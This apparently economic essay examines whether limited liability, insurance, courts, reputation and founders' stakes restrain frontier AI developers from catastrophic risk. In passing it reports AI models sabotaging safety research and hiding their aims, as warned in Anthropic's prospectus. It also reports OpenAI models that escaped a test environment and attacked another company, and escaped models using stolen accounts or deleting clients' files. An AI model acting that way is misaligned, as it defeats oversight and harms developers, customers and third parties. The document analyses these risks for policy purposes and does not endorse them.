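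At these market values, only Alphabet and Microsoft are worth more than the $2 trillion at which owners would buy the $10 billion precaution. This comparison probably overstates how careful they would be, because Alphabet's search business or Microsoft's office software might survive an AI disaster. If a court treated the AI business as a separate company, the parent might lose only its investment in that business.

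In mid-2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt many AI start-ups, but these figures also make that view outdated. That amount is now about 8 per cent of Anthropic's cash, and xAI belongs to a company worth nearly $2 trillion. Valuations have also become less extreme relative to revenue. Trout cited a valuation of OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue, whereas Anthropic's listing valued it at roughly 18 to 24 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. His doubt that $20 billion would restrain the leading companies is now better supported, but Anthropic's growth has barely reduced the shortfall it would face on a $10 trillion liability.

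### Insurance and its exclusions

Trout's estimate that a company can buy at most $20 billion of insurance cover comes from other industries. AI companies seem to have much less. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was lower. EconoFact notes that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much as its potential lawsuits might require. Some AI companies have considered "self-insuring", or setting aside their investors' money for claims. This can keep the money from being spent on something else, but it doesn't give the company any more money.

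Anthropic's insurers did not fully cover its largest settlement so far, even though the bill was near the smallest of the four sizes. The company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Semafor reported in October 2025 that some of this would come from Anthropic's own funds, and Sellers confirms that insurance did not cover it all. This is only indirect evidence of what insurers would pay after a catastrophe, because copyright policies differ from accident policies.

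Insurers have meanwhile been removing cover for AI from ordinary business policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage by April 2026. Insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a price. They can normally pay for a burnt-down shop because most other shops don't burn down that year, but they fear that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once from the businesses that rely on it.

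Some older policies may pay for harm involving AI because they don't mention it. Trout also describes a group of start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo and his own employer, that sell or help to price dedicated AI cover. They may be able to handle claims over chatbots that give bad advice or agents that delete a client's files, but for a catastrophe they would have to draw on the same pool of capital as other insurers. The $1.1 trillion surplus of American property and liability insurers also backs policies on homes, cars and factories, so only a fraction of it could go to the victims of an AI disaster.

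Insurance exclusions reduce compensation for victims more than they reduce developers' caution. An uninsured developer pays for its own accidents until its money runs out, so its owners have at least as much reason to be careful as before. But victims lose an additional source of payment, and the developer loses the outside scrutiny of an insurer that could have refused to cover it.

### What Anthropic told investors

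Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophe, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The company added that the losses might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole industry. It also doubted whether insurers had the necessary expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

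The prospectus also describes specific ways the company might lose control. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work or pass flaws on to its successors. Models have also become better at hiding their aims, which may make their alignment harder to measure.

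*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that these warnings take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Page counts are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. Investors who were warned will find it harder to sue after the share price falls, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Mowshowitz, however, concluded from the same filing that Anthropic was playing the danger down to look like a normal company. The warning about insurance deserves more weight because Trout's figures independently support it.

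In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits its risks to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for those. The omission is not surprising, because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it mirrors the judgment-proof model, in which owners ignore any harm beyond what they can lose.

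Anthropic also warned that testing a model for longer, or deciding not to release it, could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as expecting to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do much of the work of improving AI. But Anthropic says this is also one of the ways it might lose control of its systems. Investors could therefore lose their money if Anthropic is careless, but also if it is too slow.

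### What a court could make a company pay

The size of a company's assets matters only if victims have a legal claim against it. American victims would usually have to prove negligence, and the companies' own statements could help them show that a loss of control was foreseeable. Anthropic told investors that what it says publicly about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". But foreseeability alone would not prove negligence, and causation could also be difficult to prove. If an escaped model had used stolen accounts on rented servers, victims might struggle even to prove whose model it was, and most of the records would belong to the company they were suing.

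American courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued for the income they lost when thousands of residents moved away. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that businesses with no injury or property damage could not recover lost income. If an AI system disabled banks and payment networks, most of the harm might be purely financial. The damages courts could award would then be far below the real cost of the harm, so the owners would have too little incentive to prevent it, even if the company could pay every claim.

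Some lawyers would prefer to treat AI as a product, because makers of defective products can be liable to bystanders as well as buyers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, which runs a chatbot app, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling. Product liability might not cover some of the worst cases, because if a model escapes while its developer is still testing it, the developer has not yet sold it to anyone.

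The judge in Bartz, the case that led to the $1.5 billion settlement, ruled more narrowly in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. In another lawsuit, California nonprofits have asked a court to stop five groups of developers from building or deploying more capable systems, EconoTimes reported in November 2026. Such an order would take effect before any harm occurred and would not depend on what a developer could afford to pay. The nonprofits are unlikely to win, because they would have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry over a disaster that has not happened.

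### New laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, including some losses of control. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators had originally approved maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

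Penalties this small can make companies file reports but cannot make up for a cap on the owners' losses. The published plans may matter more, because if a developer skipped a test it had promised, victims would have some evidence of what the company itself considered reasonable care. Neither law gives victims a general right to sue. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

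An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier AI developers from lawsuits over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would qualify only if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In April 2026, while the bill was before the state senate, OpenAI supported it, arguing for consistent rules that reduced serious risks without holding back the technology. Anthropic opposed it, objecting to giving companies near-total protection in return for transparency.

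The threshold would create a strange incentive, because a careless developer could owe damages for an accident that cost $900 million but nothing for one that cost $2 billion. Owners would still have some reason to be careful, since they would lose a great deal if customers left. The bill would do the most harm in large but survivable disasters, where damages would otherwise be the owners' main loss.

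The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. The RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers disclose enough about how those systems work. In October 2026, Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill on AI safety and security, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026).

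The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also stops member states from capping a producer's total liability. But businesses cannot claim under it, and successful claimants can collect only from the company's own assets. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence easier to prove in other cases.

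### Whether a government would rescue a developer

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, then said that OpenAI was not seeking such a guarantee. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI at the time, replied that there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five leading developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

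His argument is convincing for a developer that simply runs out of money. Anthropic's suppliers would suffer, since it has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft. But that sum is less than 4 per cent of the combined market value of Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft alone, and the payments stretch over many years. Some other suppliers are more exposed to a bankruptcy. Broadcom, for example, sells Anthropic equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent and has bought about $1 billion of its shares, according to Zinner.

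After a loss of control, the government would find it much harder to keep a promise not to help the developer. It might need the developer's engineers, records and computers to find the escaped system and shut it down. If hospitals and ministries relied on the developer's other models, the government would need to keep those working too. It could do all this without protecting shareholders, by taking almost all the shares, as it did with AIG, and letting the business carry on.

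Politics could make a government rescue of Anthropic more or less likely. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals court upheld that label in September. An administration that has tried to do without Anthropic may feel little need to save it. But the administration also fought hard for unrestricted use of the models, and might rather take the company over than let it close. Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalisation among its political risks.

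*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) supports a government takeover if investors give up on the two companies. It argues that market pressure has turned both away from the public interest they were founded to serve. If investors had already given up on the companies, the shares would be cheap and the government would owe shareholders little compensation.

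Owners' caution depends on how much they expect to keep after a disaster. Suppose Anthropic's owners have $1.6 trillion at stake and see a 50 per cent chance that a rescue after a disaster would leave them with 40 per cent of it. Their expected loss from a disaster falls to $1.28 trillion, and the $10 billion precaution is worth $6.4 billion to them instead of $8 billion. If a rescue would leave them with nothing, expecting one does not weaken their caution. Their caution could weaken, however, if they think the government will probably nationalise the company for less than it is worth before any disaster, because they then have less to lose by taking risks in the meantime.

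A government that wanted an AI company's models to keep running would have to keep paying for chips and data centres, so the company's suppliers, like AIG's creditors, could hope for full payment even if shareholders lost everything. Some of Anthropic's suppliers can now withhold financing until it meets agreed conditions. The more confident suppliers are that a government would rescue a developer, the less reason they have to withhold financing when it starts taking dangerous risks.

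## How far reputation and executives' own money restrain risk

Other groups besides suppliers can punish a careless AI developer without going to court. Within days of an accident, customers can cancel, researchers can join a rival and regulators can delay the next product, while a court might take years to examine what happened. A developer also has more trust to lose than most companies, because businesses let its models read their files, write their code and act on their behalf. If these reactions cost the owners enough, a company might be careful even where the law would not penalize it.

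### What a damaged reputation costs

Customers have a lot of power over Anthropic at the moment, since most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook says a model going rogue could hurt investors by leading to lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployments and a loss of trust among business customers. Rolfes also thinks Anthropic needs to become so deeply embedded in its customers' work that they would find it almost impossible to switch. If it succeeds, customers will have less power to restrain it, because they won't easily be able to punish it by leaving.

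A company can also lose business by being cautious. Anthropic refused to give the Department of War unrestricted use of its models, and Nolan reports that the company warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" from the resulting dispute, whichever side wins in court. Customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Economists measure reputational losses from share prices. They estimate how much bad news reduced a company's market value, then subtract the fines, damages and clean-up costs. If a company loses $500 million of value and these costs come to $100 million, they attribute the other $400 million to reputation, meaning the profits that investors expect it to lose because people no longer want to deal with it.

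*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves almost no loss to attribute to reputation. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and shares fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when the press first reported an allegation. Reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss in value, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Companies that later paid larger fines lost more value, while the type of harm made no clear difference.

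*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell by less than in the original sample, even though the average legal penalty had risen. The evidence so far is against Mirova's suggestion that social media and the growth of sustainable investing may have made reputation matter more since 2000.

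For fraud, by contrast, Mirova notes that earlier work by the same authors attributed more than 90 per cent of the cost to lost reputation. The evidence on product recalls is mixed. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders of drug and car makers lost far more than the recalls directly cost. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of such losses.

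Trout's distinction between accidents that hurt customers and those that hurt third parties explains most of this pattern. Cheated customers buy elsewhere, and deceived investors demand a higher return. But many people who live downstream from a polluting factory never bought anything from it, so they have no business to take elsewhere. Its customers have less reason to leave, because they still get the same paint or steel at the same price.

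The same difference applies to AI agents. Suppose an agent destroys data at several client companies, whose contracts cap the developer's damages at $100 million. If the developer is worth $1 trillion and the news permanently drives away 1 per cent of its business, its owners lose another $10 billion, a hundred times the damages. If the agent did the same harm to strangers who could not prove negligence, the owners might lose very little.

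Pollution is an imperfect comparison, however, because an AI accident that hurts strangers can also alarm customers. A model that escapes from a test and attacks another company, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, might be closely related to the one a bank is about to connect to its own systems, which gives the bank a selfish reason to worry. By contrast, a chemical leak at a paint factory reveals little about the quality of the paint. Harming outsiders may therefore damage a developer's reputation more than a polluter's, at least when the accident reveals a fault that could also affect customers.

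### When one developer's disaster hurts them all

Customers often cannot tell which developers are careful. Trout points out that anyone can look up how often a chatbot makes things up, but a business can hardly foresee everything that might go wrong after it installs a complex system throughout its operations. The business therefore has to rely partly on the reputation of the developer, or of the industry as a whole. A careless developer then benefits from the good name others have earned, and a disaster at one company damages the rest.

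Nuclear accidents have harmed companies that had no part in them. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Fukushima and the 1986 Chernobyl accident also strengthened campaigns against nuclear power in countries as far away as Germany and Switzerland.

In principle, a shared reputation gives companies a reason to pay for one another's safety. Suppose five AI developers are each worth $1 trillion, and a disaster at one would destroy it and reduce the value of each of the others by 30 per cent. The $10 billion precaution from the judgment-proof example would still save the company's own owners $5 billion in expected losses, but it would also save the owners of the other four a total of $6 billion. The industry would gain $1 billion after paying for the precaution, but no company would buy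 it alone.

American nuclear operators partly solved this problem after Three Mile Island by inspecting one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout adds that the industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections when setting premiums. An operator that ignored the inspectors could therefore lose money as well as the respect of its peers. An outside insurer already covered the operators' liability before Three Mile Island and did not prevent that accident, although nobody knows how many others it did prevent.

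But companies can also protect a shared reputation by keeping quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, damaging information about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. AI developers that depended on one another's reputations might similarly prefer to settle a lawsuit before the public learned how a model had escaped.

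Competition can make reputation a stronger or weaker restraint on risk. Trout's review of economic theory finds that if customers can easily switch between similar products, companies may compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it. But reputation becomes less effective as the number of competitors grows, probably because each has smaller future profits to protect. Both results concern products that hurt their own customers, so they apply better to unreliable agents than to catastrophes.

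Fear of losing their reputation or money may not restrain some founders, because they sincerely believe their system is safe and expect to be proved right. Trout applies the unilateralist's curse, an idea about groups whose members all mean well but can each act alone. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one will release it is 41 per cent.

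### Market reactions to AI incidents

Few studies have measured how investors react to AI incidents, and even fewer have measured whether customers leave. The leading developers are hard to study because OpenAI had no public share price when its models broke out of their test environment, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026. Most of the evidence concerns companies that use AI in their services.

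Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average after a failure, and fell further at small companies and in more recent years. Inaccurate systems caused the largest falls, followed by unsafe systems, privacy breaches and unfair decisions. This ranking roughly fits the theory about victims, since an inaccurate service fails the customers who use it, while an unfair one may work well for most customers and harm a minority.

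*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (*Finance Research Letters*, 2024) found a much larger average short-term loss of 21 per cent after AI incidents at American financial companies, and a fall of 0.13 per cent over three days for the industry as a whole. But the study covered only five companies. They also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without incidents, so investors may have been reacting to the companies' weak finances as well as to the incidents.

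Investors may also punish poor risk management before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied American companies outside the technology industry around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared companies by their ESG scores, which rate how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. In the two weeks or so after the release, shares in the lowest-scoring fifth of companies returned about 4 percentage points less than shares in the highest-scoring fifth. The link between scores and returns was much stronger at companies whose work was more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the score, especially data privacy and security.

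Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to worry about rare but expensive AI failures. The price of insuring against a large fall in the shares rose more for companies with poor social scores, while analysts did not change their earnings forecasts. Low-scoring companies also did worse in November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed Sam Altman. That event revealed little about how useful AI would be, so it is a good check on the first result.

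A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, which could give managers a reason to improve. However, investors were apparently willing to own the riskier companies if they expected to earn enough. Among the companies most exposed to AI, buying the low scorers and betting against the high scorers would have returned about 55 per cent over 2023 and 2024, which Ceccarelli and Wang interpret as payment for bearing the risk. The risks investors priced were lawsuits, fines and data breaches that would reduce the company's own value, so harm to strangers that cost the company nothing would not have affected its share price.

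These studies may also miss part of the damage. They usually compare a company's share price with an index of similar companies to remove the effect of other news. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) points out that AI news about one company can move the whole index. If a developer's shares fall by 10 per cent after an accident, and the same accident pulls the index down by 4 per cent, a simple comparison shows a loss of only 6 per cent. The error is largest for accidents that damage the whole industry's reputation.

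Economists disagree about how much share prices fall even after ordinary cyberattacks, for which they have hundreds of cases. In some estimates, the average company loses hundreds of millions of dollars in market value on the day the attack is reported, while others show no reliable average effect after correcting for statistical biases. A developer's share price may therefore not fall heavily after every serious AI incident.

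### Bank executives before 2008

Reputational losses fall on shareholders, so they should matter most to executives who own a lot of shares. Banks before the 2008 crisis are a good test of this, because their chief executives had very different amounts of their own money at stake.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 large American banks and financial companies. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times that year's pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each executive's stake by its dollar gain from a 1 per cent rise in the share price. If large stakes made executives careful, companies whose chief executives had larger stakes should have done better in the crisis.

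Companies whose executives held larger stakes did worse during the crisis. A stake one standard deviation larger, or nearly five times as large, was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) 10.5 points lower. Stock options and large cash bonuses, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no clear link with worse results.

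The executives had not seen the crisis coming. More than three-quarters of them reported no sales of their own shares in 2007 and 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none who had hedged against a fall. On average they lost $31.5 million on their shares, about half of what those shares had been worth, although the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that these executives took risks they mistakenly believed were good for shareholders and for themselves.

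In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) disputed that such losses ruled out bad incentives. They added up, in 2009 dollars, what the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks had gained and lost since 2000, apart from their salaries.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and options held at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
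| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Shares left after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

The executives at both banks had been selling shares every year before the collapse, and neither bank took back any bonuses. Many people still assumed that the collapse had ruined the chief executives, because each one's shares had lost more than $900 million in value since their peak in early 2007. Executives had to wait five years before selling most of the shares they received as pay, but this did little to stop the selling because those who had worked there for a long time had an older award they could sell each year. Shareholders who held on from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money.

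Bebchuk and colleagues agree with Fahlenbrach and Stulz that the executives did not expect the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold everything. But unlike Fahlenbrach and Stulz, they argue that nobody can rule out the effect of incentives just because the executives lost so much in the last year. An executive who collects money each year based on recent results has a reason to raise those results, even if doing so increases the risk of a huge loss at some unknown date. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives may simply have failed to see the danger.

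Bebchuk and colleagues show that executives at two banks had bad incentives, but they don't compare those banks with others, so they cannot show that the incentives changed anyone's decisions. Fahlenbrach and Stulz do compare banks, but confident executives may both keep more shares and take more risks, so the shares may not have caused the losses. The two papers' findings are compatible, because an executive could hold a large stake at the end of 2006, lose most of it and still be far richer than in 2000.

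Owning more shares may not make an executive more careful, because shares increase the executive's gains from a risk as well as the losses. In the judgment-proof example, an executive who owned 1 per cent of the $1 trillion developer would pay $100 million of the cost of the precaution and avoid $50 million of expected losses. With 10 per cent, the same executive would pay $1 billion and avoid $500 million, so the precaution would still not be worth its cost to the executive.

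A large stake encourages caution only if its owner would mind losing it more than they would enjoy doubling it. Most people would, but the effect weakens once they have enough money elsewhere to stay rich even if the company fails. An AI executive who has sold $1 billion of shares can afford to take risks with the rest. Unlimited personal liability, by contrast, increases what someone can lose but not what they can gain. This may be why the New England bankers with more household property at risk ran safer banks, while the chief executives with more shares in 2006 did not.

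Bebchuk and colleagues recommend tying pay more closely to long-term results. Making executives wait longer to sell their shares, and letting companies take back bonuses, would remove some of the reward for a risky release that looks successful for a year or two. But these reforms align executives with long-term shareholders, whose losses from a catastrophe are capped at what they invested. The reforms could stop executives from taking undue risks with shareholders' money and still leave both groups willing to risk other people's safety.

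### Disasters that come without a warning

Reputation cannot raise the cap on the owners' losses, because the share price already reflects customers' trust. After a $1 billion accident, losing customers could cost the owners several times the damages and make up for weak negligence law. A $10 trillion disaster would destroy the company and its reputation with it, so the owners would lose the same amount however customers reacted. Reputation would also have no effect after human extinction, since no customers would be left.

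Reputation restrains risk best when small failures come before large ones. If agents that are likely to cause a catastrophe first ignore instructions or delete files, customers will complain and the developer will have a commercial reason to fix the underlying fault. Customers would not complain about a model that behaved well until it had the means to escape, so the developer would not have that reason to fix it.

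The public also has to hear about the small failures. The AI Incident Database, which supplied the 962 cases in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), takes its reports from the news and other media, so a model that nearly escapes from a laboratory may never appear in it. Developers have a reason to keep such incidents secret, because they could lose customers. California's reporting law does little to change this, because its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far less than a developer could lose if its customers found out.

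## What AI founders have said, own and done

Several founders of AI companies have warned that the technology could kill everyone, and limited liability protects only their money, not their lives. A founder who believed these warnings would want a controllable system even if no court, insurer or customer demanded one. Some of them also hold enough votes to put safety ahead of profit whatever other shareholders want. Together, these facts are the best reason to expect frontier developers to be more careful than the judgment-proof model predicts.

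### Warnings of extinction

In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for this century. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 Altman, Legg, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

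A few founders have given numerical estimates of the risk. Amodei said in 2023 that there was a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and in September 2025 he put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent. Both figures include disasters short of extinction. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of ending humanity. Hassabis has declined to give a figure, but said in 2025 that the risk was probably not negligible. The exception is Mark Zuckerberg, who called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible" in 2017 and in July 2025 said only that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

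Critics sometimes dismiss these warnings as advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. This objection applies better to recent statements, which can help a company attract researchers and win over regulators. Advertising does not explain the early warnings, because Legg and Altman had nothing comparable to sell at the time.

### Who could put safety first

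| Company | Leader's stake and votes | Who could overrule the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei owns about 2%; he and six other founders together cast 50.1% of general votes | The board, most of which a separate trust elects |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman received no shares in the 2025 restructuring | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis has no control over its parent, Alphabet | Alphabet's management and board, and its founders, who hold 52.9% of the votes |
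| xAI | Elon Musk holds most of the votes at its parent, SpaceX | No group of outside shareholders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% and holds most of the votes | No group of outside shareholders |

Anthropic's founders vote through a jointly owned company that holds a single special share. Its seven members decide by majority, so any four control the vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, according to Lichtenberg. The share lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

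That vote fills only three of the board's seven seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, has been a trustee since June 2026. Zinner explains that the trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. The trust's share carries no claim on profits. The directors it elects could in principle replace a chief executive who took too many risks, or protect a cautious one from the other directors.

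Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the trust use that power against the founders. The trust was also slow to acquire the power. It was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors when Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* appeared in 2025. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies, the founders can now block such a change but cannot make it alone.

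OpenAI's foundation appears to have stronger formal powers. It received about 26 per cent of the company in the October 2025 restructuring, and it can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so they would often be checking their own decisions.

OpenAI's earlier non-profit board had similar powers and used them to dismiss Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of those employees expected to sell shares soon at a high price. A board that wants to stop a dangerous project may face a similar revolt.

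Hassabis has less formal power than the other leaders. DeepMind spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and Google ended the talks in 2021. His warnings are therefore weak evidence of what Alphabet would do. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold the deciding votes at Alphabet, have said much less about extinction than he has.

### One death out of eight billion

A founder's wish to stay alive can justify a precaution that their shares alone would not. Suppose the disaster in the judgment-proof example is human extinction, and the $10 billion precaution again cuts its probability from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A founder who owns 2 per cent of the $1 trillion developer pays $200 million of the cost. In return, the founder avoids an expected loss of $100 million on the shares and becomes half a percentage point more likely to survive. That extra chance of survival is worth the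 remaining $100 million to anyone who values their own life at more than $20 billion, the value of the founder's whole stake. Some very rich people probably value their lives that highly.

A small investor has an even better reason to buy the same extra chance of survival. Someone with $10,000 of shares would pay $100 for it. But small investors have almost no say in a developer's decisions, and few know what its safety staff know.

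A founder who fears only for their own life still takes very little of the harm into account. If they valued their life at $40 billion, they would want the company to pay up to $15 billion for this precaution. The precaution would be worth $40 trillion to humanity if everyone's life were worth just $1 million. Founders who care about other people will take some of that larger value into account, and Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company.

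Fear of death also matters less in disasters that most people survive. A billionaire can leave a city, pay for private doctors and live on other investments. Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he kept emergency supplies and had land in California he could fly to.

### How much risk a person would accept

Founders also expect AI to bring enormous benefits, and some people would risk their lives for those. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how much risk might be worth taking. In this model, AI raises economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent, but there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone. The value of a year of life depends on consumption, c:

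u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The number γ measures risk aversion, or how quickly the happiness gained from extra consumption shrinks. If γ is greater than 1, no amount of consumption can raise u above ū. If γ equals 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, which has no upper limit.

Let U₀ be the total value of life without AI and U₁ its total value if AI goes well. People should accept any chance of extinction smaller than 1 − U₀/U₁. Jones assumes that Americans value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year, and finds these limits:

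| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

People with a risk aversion (γ) of 2 or 3 would refuse most gambles for greater wealth, because more money would add little to their well-being. They would accept more risk for longer lives, which directly offset the risk of death. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also found that the acceptable risk depends on risk aversion, using a model where the danger grows with the economy. In that model, people with a γ above 1 would tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast AI made the economy grow.

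In Jones's model, rich people should be more cautious about AI than poor people. Someone who consumes 100 times as much as the average American and has a γ of 2 should accept an existential risk of at most about 0.05 per cent in exchange for faster growth. If AI would also halve that person's death rate, the limit rises to 25 per cent. If the person has 40 years left to live, instead of the 100 that Jones assumes, it rises further, to about 36 per cent.

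A founder who already has more money than they could ever spend might therefore still take a large risk in the hope of a longer life. Several founders do care about living longer. Altman put $180 million into a company that aims to extend healthy life by ten years. Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he started out as a biologist hoping to treat diseases that had affected his family.

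The model leaves out other things founders may want, such as fame, power or a place in history. Musk said in July 2025 that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Someone with that preference might accept a risk that would horrify most of the other people exposed to it. In slides for a later paper, Jones suggested that entrepreneurs might not be very risk averse, although nobody has measured the risk aversion of these founders.

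*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) shows that even selfish people should want a lot of safety spending. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's output per person. Across millions of simulations, the best level of spending averaged about 8 per cent of national income, even with no weight on future generations. The calculation assumes that everyone shares the cost. A developer that acts alone pays the full cost of safety that benefits everyone, so a selfish founder could sincerely want strict rules for the industry and still decline to follow them alone.

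### Who chooses to build

The people who run AI companies are likely to be more optimistic than others who understand the danger. Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that a new system will kill everyone. The true figure is 10 per cent, and their estimates run evenly from 1 per cent to 19 per cent. If all ten share Jones's limit of 4.9 per cent, only the two most optimistic will build the system, and their estimates will average 2 per cent. They may be sincere and prepared to stop at 5 per cent. The unilateralist's curse thus affects who starts a company as well as who releases a model.

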